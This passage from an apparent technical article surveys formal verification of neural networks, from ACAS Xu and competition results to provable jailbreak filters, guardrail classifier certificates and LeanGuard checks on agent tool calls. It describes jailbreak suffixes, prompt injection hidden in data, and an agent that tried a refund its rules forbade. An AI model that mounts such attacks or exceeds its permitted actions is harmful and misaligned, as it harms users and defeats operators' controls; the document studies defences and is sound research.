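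In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a logic solver for ReLU networks, and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Reluplex extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming. It lets some units temporarily break the rule r = ReLU(z), repairs them one at a time, and splits into cases only when repairs keep failing. The tests covered ten properties that the networks' advice should satisfy over ranges of encounters. One property limited the score for "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder was far away and much slower. The Reluplex paper also contains the proof that verifying such properties of ReLU networks is NP-hard.

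The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition's version has 186 questions, because four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each. Ladner and colleagues report that by 2026, three tools had decided all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per question. One of them, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45.

Results on the same 186 properties show what each technique contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear bounds and never splits, proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Agate, an unfinished tool that combines plain intervals with splitting, proved 85. The remaining 47 properties are false, and for each one the successful tools found an encounter in which the network violates it.

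### What verifiers can decide now

In 2025 the competition ranked seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the main track, or 95.4%. In July 2026 thirteen tools took part and α,β-CROWN won again, deciding 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 93.8%. The percentage fell because the questions were harder. On the sixteen benchmarks that were in the main track both years, the number of questions the winner left undecided fell from 124 to 94.

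In 2026 the winner proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, so a decided question can mean that the network lacks the property. Almost a third of the questions in the total concern the sentence classifiers described in the first section. The winner decided all of those and 90.9% of the rest.

The runner-up was Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It decided 3,108 questions and gave no wrong answers.

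| Benchmark (2026) | Task of the networks | Parameters | Questions | Decided by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Collision-avoidance advice | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Collins RUL | Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 100% |
| VGG-16 | Image classification | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| MetaRoom | Object recognition for indoor robots | 466,000–7.4 million | 100 | 99% |
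| TinyImageNet | Image classification | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CORA | Image classification | 575,000–1.1 million | 180 | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| ViT | Image classification with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of the largest network but only 123 of 200 for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers multiply varying quantities together and use exponentials, and straight lines approximate these operations less well than they approximate a function with a single bend. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result may be unreliable. The benchmark's proposers had removed nearly every question for which a counterexample could be found, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and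 ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

The size of the input region matters too. In MetaRoom, the question is whether a robot's classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. In the transformer questions, each colour value in the picture can change by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

These percentages don't measure how often a verifier would succeed on a randomly chosen picture, because the CIFAR-100 and ViT benchmarks exclude pictures that the basic CROWN method could already handle. This lowers the verifiers' success rates. Konstantin Kaulen's measurements for another benchmark avoid this problem. Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. One network labelled 83.5% of the pictures correctly. For 66.0% of all the pictures,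 the verifier also proved that the label would stay correct under any change of up to 2 on the 255-point scale. It ran out of time on 6.6%.

A wider version of that network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the share of pictures with proofs fell to 60.3% and the share that timed out rose to 14.3%. A network that Kaulen trained to withstand larger changes, of up to 8, labelled only 57.2% of pictures correctly and had proofs for 35.5%.

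Competition entrants can tune their tools to the benchmarks in advance. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, instead tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers with default settings, as an ordinary user would. On 2,500 questions about ReLU networks that read handwritten digits, at least one of the five verifiers that ran on CPUs decided 1,913, but only 42 were decided by all five. Someone who needs a particular proof may do better to try several verifiers than to rely on the competition winner.

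### One input or the whole domain

Most of the image benchmarks concern *local robustness*, meaning a classifier gives the same label to every input within a small distance of a given input. A developer checks this for many test inputs and reports the share that pass, such as Kaulen's 66.0%. That share predicts future performance only if future inputs resemble the test inputs.

Spammers and malware writers change their methods, so new inputs to a security classifier often do not resemble earlier ones. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, point out that an attacker may also look for new inputs that have no local guarantee. They therefore train classifiers to satisfy *global* properties, which hold for every possible input.

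A classifier cannot be locally robust everywhere and still distinguish harmless inputs from harmful ones. A series of small steps can lead from a harmless input to a harmful one, and if no step changes the label, both inputs get the same label. Chen and colleagues instead propose properties that restrict how an attacker can gain from changing particular features. The classifier gives each input x a score F(x) and flags the input as malicious if the score is at least 0.

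*Monotonicity* means that increasing a chosen feature, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the score. One example is detecting web pages that secretly use a visitor's computer to mine cryptocurrency. Such pages often run many background tasks, called web workers. If the score is monotonic in the number of workers, an attacker cannot make a page look less suspicious by adding workers. Removing some might help the attacker evade detection, but it would also slow the mining.

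*Stability* limits how much one feature can matter. If two inputs x and x′ differ only in that feature, then

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c

for a fixed number c, however large the difference in the feature is. It follows that an input with a score of c or more stays flagged whatever the attacker does to that feature. A third property, *high confidence*, covers a set of features that are cheap to change. If the classifier considers an input malicious with a probability of at least, say, 98%, no change to those features can make it label the input benign.

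Their classifier is a collection of if-then rules rather than a neural network. Each rule that applies adds a learned number to the score. Training alternates with verification. In one example, the verifier finds two pages that are identical except that one has one web worker and the other has three, and the page with one worker gets the higher score. This breaks monotonicity, so the training program adds a constraint that the page with one worker must not score higher than the page with three, and retrains the classifier for one pass through the data. The verifier then looks for another counterexample, and the process ends when there are none.

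Chen and colleagues measured how such guarantees affect the accuracy of a classifier that detects spam accounts on Twitter. Compared with a standard model with no guarantees, a version that satisfied five global properties had a true positive rate 5.4% lower and a false positive rate 0.1% higher. These rates come from tests, which the proofs cannot replace, because a classifier that labels everything harmless would satisfy all three properties above while catching no spam.

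Global properties that compare two inputs are only now becoming routine in the neural network verification competition. Until 2026, the competition's standard file format could not express a property involving two runs of the same network. The new format can, and one of the first benchmarks to require it contains 50 monotonicity questions about the ACAS Xu networks. Four tools refuted all 50. Training a network for accuracy evidently does not make it monotonic, so a developer who wants monotonicity has to train for it.

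### Checking the range of the inputs

Many useful proofs cover a limited region of inputs, and a deployed network may receive inputs outside it. The absolute-value network in the first section outputs at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1, but it outputs 5 when x is 5.

A range check closes this gap. It passes x to the network only if −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and otherwise uses a fallback, such as a fixed safe output. The verifier has proved the property for every input in this region, so the property holds for every input the check accepts, including inputs chosen by an attacker and inputs unlike any test data. For a network with five inputs, the check consists of ten comparisons, which are easy to prove correct.

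The check can also use an incomplete or failed proof. The property y ≤ 0.8 is false for the absolute-value network on the full range, but true for x between −0.8 and 0.8. If the engineer narrows the check to that range, every accepted input satisfies the property, but a fifth of the original range is rejected. Similarly, when branch and bound runs out of time with a few pieces undecided, the check can accept only inputs from the pieces already proved. How much this limits the network's use depends on how often ordinary inputs are rejected, since the fallback has to handle them all.

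The guarantee holds only if the check examines the same numbers that the network receives. If another program converts feet to metres after the check, the proof no longer applies. The check must also handle "not a number", the special value that computers produce for calculations such as 0/0. Any size comparison with this value is false, so a check that rejects x if x < −1 or x > 1 lets it through, while one that accepts x only if x ≥ −1 and x ≤ 1 stops it.

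Range checks suit networks with a few inputs whose normal values fill a simple region. They do little for image classifiers. Pixel ranges set around one picture of a 7 would admit hardly anything except near-copies of it, and ranges wide enough to admit all pictures would include many with no clear correct label. An accepted input may also be wrong, like the cart's faulty distance reading in the previous section, in which case the proof covers the network's response to the situation the input describes rather than the real one.

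## Certificates for text filters and safety classifiers

The range checks in the previous section suit networks that take a few numbers as input. A filter in front of a chatbot takes text, and how much engineers can prove about it depends on whether it checks the text's format or its meaning.

### Proving a format check correct

A *parser* is a program that reads raw bytes and identifies the parts of a message. Suppose a message begins with the length of the text that follows. If the stated length is 500 bytes but only 20 bytes of text follow, a parser that doesn't check the length also reads the next 480 bytes of the computer's memory, which may hold someone else's data.

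EverParse, a tool from Microsoft Research, rules out such errors by proof. An engineer describes the format, and EverParse generates a parser in C along with a computer-checked proof. The proof shows that, for every possible string of bytes, the parser never reads outside the message and accepts only the messages that fit the description, and all of them. For some formats it also shows that no two strings of bytes stand for the same message, so nobody can get a blocked message through by encoding it differently. Microsoft uses these parsers in Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines.

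The proof can be complete because the format description is itself the specification. Other simple rules, such as a maximum length or a list of permitted characters, are just as easy to state exactly. But a well-formed request can still be harmful.

### Why meaning is harder

To prove that a filter catches a request however the user words it, a verifier would need a precise description of all the wordings. Kezins and colleagues call this an open problem. The number of edits that turn one text into another is the obvious measure of distance between them, but it doesn't reliably track meaning. A single edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, as the "not" example in the first section shows, and many edits can leave it almost unchanged. For example, "What time does the museum open?" is five word edits away from "When can visitors enter the museum?"

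Researchers have proved guarantees for sets that they can describe precisely. Some certificates cover all texts within a few edits of a given text. Others cover small changes to the numbers that represent words inside a model, or a region around a model's internal representations of known harmful prompts. None of these sets contains every rewording of a request.

### Erase-and-check

Extra text can make a filter miss a harmful request that it would otherwise catch. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, gave an early guarantee against this, with a procedure called *erase-and-check*. The simplest version deals with text added at the end of a prompt:

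1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any version of it.

The proof is short. Let P be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and suppose someone adds j tokens to the end, where j is at most d. After erasing j tokens, the procedure runs the filter on exactly P, and the filter flags it.

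The procedure's detection rate on altered prompts is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on the originals. If the filter is partly random, as when a language model samples its answers, the same inequality holds for the probability of detection. A vocabulary the size of GPT-2's allows about 10⁹⁴ possible additions of 20 tokens, and the procedure covers them all with 21 runs of the filter.

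Kumar and colleagues first used the language model Llama 2 as the filter. It flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, so 92% is also the guaranteed detection rate for those requests with any addition of up to d tokens. They then trained a small classifier for the task, based on the model DistilBERT, and it flagged all 120 of the AdvBench requests they had held back for testing.

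The theorem is exact, but the 92% was measured on one set of harmful requests, and a different set would give a different figure. Requests that the filter misses in their original form get no protection. The proof also requires one of the erased versions to match the original request exactly, so the added text must not change how the original splits into tokens.

### What the extra checks cost

Each additional check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes on different versions of a prompt are independent. With 21 checks, the share of harmless prompts that it flags at least once is

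1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 0.19

or 19%. Kumar and colleagues measured a much smaller loss. With Llama 2 as the filter and up to 20 erased tokens, the procedure still labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly. One likely reason is that the versions are nearly the same text, so a filter that is right about one is usually right about the others.

The harmless prompts in that test came from ChatGPT. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger loss of performance on a standard set of 541 ordinary instructions with checkable requirements, such as writing a letter entirely in lower case. Qwen2.5 met the requirements 61.6% of the time without erase-and-check and 34.4% with it. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the rate fell from 63.2% to 47.2%. The loss evidently depends heavily on the filter and on what people ask.

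Computing time is the other limit. The procedure has to try erasing every possible block if the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt, and every combination of tokens if they can also be scattered. For a 20-token input with up to six added tokens, it needs 7 checks when the additions are at the end, 106 when they form one block anywhere, and 60,460 when they are scattered. For a 100-token input, the scattered case needs about 1.3 billion. With the DistilBERT filter, Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 28 seconds per prompt for six scattered tokens, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single block of up to 30 tokens.

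A faster variant gives up the guarantee and checks only a random 30% of the erased versions of each prompt. In tests, it took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt and caught over 90% of the altered prompts that one known attack program produced, but this result may not hold for other additions.

### Smoothing by random edits

Erase-and-check covers only additions, but *randomised smoothing* can cover other changes. The wrapper makes many randomly edited copies of a text, runs a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. A small change to the text affects only some of the copies, so it can change only some of the votes.

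Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and each copy shows 10 of them at random and hides the rest. Someone replaces four tokens. The probability that a copy shows none of the four is

ρ = (90 × 89 × 88 × 87)/(100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.65

Such a copy is the same as it would have been without the replacements, so it gets the same label. With four replacements, at most 35% of the votes can change. If the classifier labels 90% of the original text's copies harmful, it must label at least 55% of the altered text's copies harmful, so the majority label is still harmful. This holds for any four tokens and any replacements. With five replacements, ρ is about 0.58 and the vote could fall to 48%, so the certificate covers at most four.

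Nobody can run every possible copy, so the wrapper estimates the vote from a sample, and so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. It guarantees that the label stays the same, but not that the label is correct.

Hiding more tokens strengthens the certificate but makes classification harder, since the classifier has to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its words. Showing 70 of the 100 tokens would make classification much easier, but a single replaced token would then appear in 70% of the copies. If it changed the votes on all of those copies, even a unanimous vote would fall to 30%, so there would be no certificate.

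Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report certificates that cover 14.6 replaced tokens on average while showing 70% of the tokens. Their theorem requires the winning label's lead, as a share of the votes, to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but their proof derives a stricter condition, a lead of more than 2(1 − ρ). For one replaced token ρ is 0.3, so the lead would have to exceed 1.4. No lead can exceed 1, so the proof supports no certificate at that setting.

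### Which edits the certificates cover

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) covers every combination of token insertions, deletions and replacements up to a limit computed for each text. It makes its copies of each text by deleting tokens at random. This covers all three kinds of edit because deleting the tokens that differ makes two similar texts identical.

Huang and colleagues' method deletes a larger share of longer texts. In one version, if the average text has 200 tokens and the method deletes 90% of it, then it deletes 98% of a 1,000-token text, leaving about 20 tokens in both cases. Compared with a fixed deletion rate, the method covered over 50% more edits on average, with little or no loss of accuracy. They also report that the median number of texts covered grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which amounts to about five more edits, since each additional edit multiplies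 the number of texts by roughly a million.

They tested the method on reviews, spam and unreliable news, but not on harmful requests to a chatbot. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied such requests in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, but their certificates are small. For a detector built on GPT-4o, the certificates cover an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in an AdvBench request. For one built on Llama-3-8B, they cover an average of 6.41, but only within a padded region that represents text added at the end. Neither set of certificates covers insertions or deletions elsewhere in the request.

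*CluCERT* (2025) makes its copies by hiding random words and replacing them with similar ones, which keeps the copies closer to ordinary language. Its certificates, too, cover changes to a small number of words.

A paraphrase usually changes more of a request than these certificates allow, so the proof doesn't cover it, though the filter may still catch it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, describing edit distance as a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning.

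### Guarantees that rest on measured refusals

Other methods apply the vote to the chatbot's replies. SmoothLLM, the best known, defends against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt, sends each copy to the chatbot and goes with the majority of the replies. Its original guarantee assumed that jailbreak text added to a harmful request stops working completely once k or more of the added characters change.

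Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that it fails. The attacks' success rate fell steadily as more characters changed, but it didn't reach zero. They therefore assume only that the added text still works with probability at most ε after k or more changes, and they estimate k and ε from measured attacks. In one example, k is 6 and ε is 5%.

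If 100 characters of a 240-character prompt are the added text, and 24 characters are changed at random in each copy, at least six of the changes fall in the added text about 98% of the time. Each copy therefore gets a safe reply with a probability of at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. With ten copies, the chance that fewer than five replies are safe is about 1 in 50,000.

The theorem behind that figure needs ε to hold for each individual piece of added text, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from an average over many. If 5% of such texts survived any change and the other 95% never did, the average would still be 5%, but voting would do nothing about the 5% that survive. An attack unlike the ones they measured could also have a quite different success rate. The result bounds how well the defence does against text that behaves as assumed, but it doesn't certify any set of rewordings.

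The word "guaranteed" in the title of Lin and colleagues' paper needs the same qualification. Their method disrupts each copy at random and then has it rewritten as normal text before the chatbot answers. They prove that N copies give a majority of refusals with probability at least 1 − ε if the chance α of refusing a single copy satisfies

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/2N)

With ten copies and ε = 5%, α must be at least 0.89. The theorem is a general fact about voting, so whether α is that high for a particular prompt has to be measured. If α is below one half, adding copies makes a wrong majority more likely.

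In tests, the strongest of three known attack methods still succeeded in 1% to 38% of attempts, depending on the model. The best version preserved more of the chatbot's usefulness than erase-and-check. With it, Qwen2.5 met 58.0% of the requirements in ordinary instructions. Using ten copies raised the running time from 0.7 to 7.7 seconds.

### Small shifts in word embeddings

A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. Unlike words, these numbers can change by tiny amounts, so verifiers can use the bound-propagation methods from the previous section. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) applies these methods to a toy toxic-comment classifier, which reads one word at a time and updates a running summary of eight numbers.

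A summary of one number shows the main difficulty. Let x be the summary, and let each new word u change it to ax + bu. If every u can be wrong by up to δ, then after T words x can be wrong by up to

bδ(1 + a + a² + … + aᵀ⁻¹)

for positive a and b. With a = 0.9, the total never exceeds 10bδ, however long the text is. With a = 1.1, it reaches about 4,450bδ after 64 words, and the bounds become useless.

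Thapliyal therefore penalises the classifier during training if the corresponding quantity for its eight-number summary exceeds 1. This raised the share of correctly classified comments with a certificate from 41% to 59% for shifts of up to 0.0001 in every embedding number, and from 0.3% to 25.7% for shifts of up to 0.001.

At a radius of 0.0001, 59% of comments have certificates. That radius is well below the average distance between a word's embedding and that of the same word with a letter missing, so the certificates don't cover a typical typing error.

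Thapliyal also built a larger detector for harmful prompts, but the theorem doesn't apply to it. A much simpler detector, which averages the embeddings and takes a weighted sum of the result, caught all 520 AdvBench requests, while the larger one caught 517. The simple detector can have a formal guarantee, although Thapliyal writes that it cannot. If each embedding number shifts by at most δ, so does each average, and the weighted sum changes by at most δ times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

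### Verifying a classifier's last layer

The guardrail classifiers that Kezins and colleagues study end in a weighted sum too. The transformer turns a prompt into a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, and the last layer computes the score

f(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b)

The *sigmoid* function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and increases with z. The classifier flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

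Now take a box in which each xᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. Each term of the sum can be minimised separately, by using the lower limit where the weight is positive and the upper limit where it is negative. The lowest value of the whole sum is therefore

z_min = min(w₁l₁, w₁u₁) + … + min(w_dl_d, w_du_d) + b

Because σ is increasing, σ(z_min) is the lowest score in the box. If it is above τ, the last layer flags every point in the box. If it isn't, the corner that gives z_min is a counterexample. The check is exact, and it is quick even for a model with billions of parameters because it skips all the layers before the last.

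For example, suppose each prompt is represented by two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and let z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 and τ = 0.5. Three known harmful prompts at (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2) score 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, so the classifier flags all three. The smallest axis-aligned box around them has x₁ from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 2. Its lowest score is at the corner (1, 2), where z = −1 and the score is 0.27. The proof fails because this score is below τ, even though no known harmful prompt is at that corner.

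The three points lie on a slanted line, so a box rotated to align with it shrinks to the line segment between the first and last points. Along that segment z equals x₁, which is at least 1, so the lowest score is 0.73 and the proof succeeds. Kezins and colleagues rotate their boxes for this reason. They rotate the weights in the same way, so the rotation introduces no error.

### What the counterexamples mean

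Kezins and colleagues built their three classifiers from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew boxes around the representations of 10,000 harmful examples from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic text, using either one box for all the examples or a set of smaller boxes around clusters of them. For each classifier, both arrangements contained a counterexample. However, they report only one verdict for each set, so some of the smaller boxes may not contain one.

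The scores of the known harmful examples put this result in perspective:

| Classifier | Threshold | Lowest score of a known harmful example | Harmful examples caught in a test of 100 | Harmless examples flagged in a test of 100 | Probabilistic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 0.070 | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | 100 | 3 | 80% |

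Each classifier gives at least one of the 10,000 examples a score far below its threshold. Any box drawn around all the examples therefore contains a counterexample, whatever the box's shape. Running the classifier on the examples would have shown this without verification. This may not hold for the smaller boxes, because the clustering method can leave some examples out of every box, possibly including the ones with low scores.

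Kezins and colleagues take the low-scoring examples to confirm that the counterexamples are real failures and not just empty corners of the boxes. The examples do show that the classifiers miss some harmful text. But we would learn more from the exact method if it found a gap among prompts that the classifier handles correctly, or proved that there was none. An obvious next step is to draw the boxes around only the examples that each classifier catches.

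The last column comes from a second method, which replaces the box with a probability distribution. Kezins and colleagues fit one or more multidimensional bell curves to the 10,000 representations and calculate what share of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. The calculation is easy because a weighted sum of normally distributed numbers is itself normally distributed. For example, if z has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold corresponds to z = 0, the coverage is 97.7%.

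These percentages are exact for the fitted curves, but real harmful prompts may not follow them. BERT's coverage is 55%, yet it caught 86 of the 100 harmful test examples, a gap too large to be chance. Llama-3.1-8B caught all 100 but has lower coverage than GPT-2, which caught 85. The coverage figures seem to reflect how well bell curves fit each model's representations as much as how well the classifier works.

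Lowering the threshold raises coverage but makes the classifiers flag more harmless text. At a threshold of 0.13, BERT reaches 100% coverage but flags 59 of the 100 harmless test examples. At 0.15, GPT-2 reaches 98% coverage but flags 83.

A successful proof would also have covered only the last layer, with no guarantee that the transformer would place a new harmful prompt inside the box. For Llama-3.1-8B, the single box contained only 23% of the harmful examples that Kezins and colleagues had left out when drawing it, and the smaller boxes contained at most 28%. A paraphrase can therefore fall outside these regions, just as it can fall outside a limit on edits. A counterexample also cannot be turned back into text, so it may be a point that no prompt produces.

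### The evidence for production classifiers

The classifiers that AI companies use have no certificates of this kind. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen user inputs to its Claude models and the models' replies, are among the most thoroughly tested. To train them, Anthropic writes a constitution, a list of rules about which content is allowed, and has language models generate training examples from it.

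The evidence that safety classifiers work comes from red-teaming and from measurements on real traffic. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version of its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions. A later version, designed to be more practical, increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

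Such tests examine the whole classifier on real language, including the paraphrases that the certificates leave out. But like all red-teaming, they rule out only the attacks that people tried. Kezins and colleagues know of no earlier work that formally verified whether a guardrail classifier enforces its constitution.

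## Formally specified checks on an AI agent's actions

The text filters in the previous section have only partial guarantees because a harmful reply can take any wording. An *agent*, a language model that can use software tools, acts on the world in a much narrower way. It proposes a *tool call*, which names a tool and gives a value for each argument, and an ordinary program carries out the call. Engineers can place a wrapper between the agent and the program.

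Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, puts its own controls at this point. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises engineers to treat the model as an untrusted party. A pushy customer, an instruction hidden in a web page or a mistake can lead an agent to propose an $800 refund. The wrapper receives the same tool name and number each time, so rewording the request doesn't help an attacker.

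Some arguments are free text, however, and a rule that uses a classifier to check them is only as reliable as the classifier. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a bank that rejects any dispute form whose description contains a US Social Security number. The rule sends the description to a classifier and rejects the form if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.2.

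### One refund request

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a customer returns everything in an order. She paid by credit card but wants the refund in her PayPal account, and she threatens to complain if the agent refuses. The shop allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its instructions but still tried to send the money to PayPal.

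*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a wrapper that enforces rules of this kind from outside the model. Engineers write the rules in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. A small trusted program checks every proof. LeanGuard would handle Garcia's refund as follows.

1. It intercepts the call before the refund tool receives it and treats everything in the call as unverified.
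2. It gathers evidence from sources that the model cannot alter. It looks up the order's owner, status and payment method in the shop's database, and it consults its own log of earlier events. A message claiming that a manager has approved the refund does not count as evidence.
3. It evaluates three kinds of rule. A *permit* makes a class of calls possible, a *requirement* adds a condition that must also hold, and a *forbid* blocks a call whatever else is true. A permit covers the shop's return tool. The requirements include that the customer has logged in, owns the order and has confirmed this exact return, that the shop has delivered the goods, and that the money goes to an allowed destination. PayPal fails the last one.
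4. It refuses the call, and the refund tool never runs.

If the agent had proposed the credit card instead, LeanGuard would have recorded the call as in progress before running it. That way, if the refund tool stops responding and the agent tries again, the log already contains a refund whose outcome is unknown, so LeanGuard can refuse the duplicate. A customer's confirmation likewise works only once and only for the action the customer saw.

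LeanGuard treats missing or malformed data as an error, separate from true and false, and refuses any call whose evaluation produces one. Treating missing data as false would be dangerous when a rule contains a negation, such as "the refund must not go to a different account". If the database had no payment method on record for the order, a program could evaluate "the refund goes to a different account" as false and count the rule as satisfied.

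### The admission rule and its theorem

The complete rule for a call is short:

allow = (at least one permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no forbid holds) and (no error occurs)

It uses only the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to that call. All four conditions must hold, so a broad permit cannot override an unmet requirement.

Many rules depend on earlier events as well as the present state, and LeanGuard has three operators for expressing them. PREVIOUS means something was true at the last relevant event, ONCE means a matching event has happened at any earlier time, and SINCE means a condition has held continuously since a certain event. An engineer can limit each operator to a time window and to events that concern one customer, conversation or order. Without the second limit, looking up one order might satisfy a rule requiring the agent to look up another.

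A program that evaluates such formulas could contain a bug, such as counting an event that falls just outside the window. Sankar and colleagues therefore gave the formulas a second, purely mathematical definition and proved that the program gives the same result for every possible history. From this they derived their main theorem, that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the admission rule under the mathematical definition. Lean checks the proofs when an engineer builds the policy, so LeanGuard does not have to construct a proof for each call.

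The theorem concerns LeanGuard's decisions. Sankar and colleagues add two conditions to conclude that the agent can never make a change that the policy denies. The evidence must faithfully reflect the real state of the database or other environment, and every consequential tool call must pass through LeanGuard. The cart in the second section similarly needed an accurate sensor and no maintenance port that bypasses the monitor.

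The cart also needed a fallback controller, but here a refusal is enough, since an agent that does nothing breaks no rule about what it may do. The induction argument therefore works without predicting the future. However, refusing calls can only enforce rules that prohibit actions, so LeanGuard can stop an agent from refunding an order twice but cannot make it answer every complaint within a day.

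### What the check cost in tests

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Each company has a written policy. A language model drafted Lean versions of the parts that concern tool calls, and people corrected the drafts, producing 45 rules in 583 lines.

The same models were tested with and without the check on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents. In a direct attack, the user gives the agent a malicious instruction, and in an indirect attack, the instruction is hidden in data that the agent reads.

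| Measure | No check | LeanGuard, refusal only | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: runs in which a forbidden call took effect | at least 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | not tested | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | not tested | 3.8% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | not tested | 12.5% |

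The 2.0% is 28 of 1,390 runs, which together contained 33 forbidden calls. The true number may be much higher, because Sankar and colleagues could not determine afterwards whether a customer had agreed to a change. In the runs with LeanGuard, it stopped 338 calls for changes that the customer had not confirmed. The zeros follow from the design, because LeanGuard's own policy defines which calls are forbidden and LeanGuard runs only the calls that this policy allows.

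When LeanGuard only refused a call, task completion fell by 3.8 percentage points, too large a drop to attribute to chance. When it also told the agent which rule it had broken and how to satisfy it, completion fell by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. The loss was larger in the shop tasks, where completion fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with feedback. A rule that each order may be modified only once may have contributed. It is stricter than the shop's written policy, and it blocked 158 calls.

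To look for violations that the Lean rules miss, Sankar and colleagues had the largest Qwen model compare the transcripts with the written policies. It flagged 9.7% of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5% with LeanGuard and feedback. LeanGuard had allowed every call in the latter group. Some flags were mistakes, but others concerned rules that nobody had translated into Lean, such as a limit on a customer's total data top-ups. In a few cases the evidence was wrong because the language model that simulated the confirmation screen had recorded consent that did not match what the customer had said.

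The DTap figures are harder to interpret because Sankar and colleagues let the agents read the customer's own records and public data but not change anything. This stops attackers from tricking an agent into a bad booking or trade, but it also blocks legitimate ones. Completion of harmless tasks fell to zero in travel, finance and law. In medicine, LeanGuard blocked agents from registering patients, which accounts for about half of all the harmless tasks lost. The phone-company tasks are a better guide because they rarely require changes. Agents still completed about 75% of the harmless tasks there, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A deployment that grants the permissions its tasks need would probably fall somewhere between these results, but nobody has measured one.

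In all, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, but it did not allow a call that changed anything in any of them. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a wrong bill amount, a request for passport details under a false pretext, or a manipulated diagnosis. The theorem held in every case, but preventing this kind of harm requires a text filter.

### After a refusal

An agent that receives only a refusal often repeats the same call. On τ²-bench, feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the number of actions that agents corrected and completed from 34 to 48.

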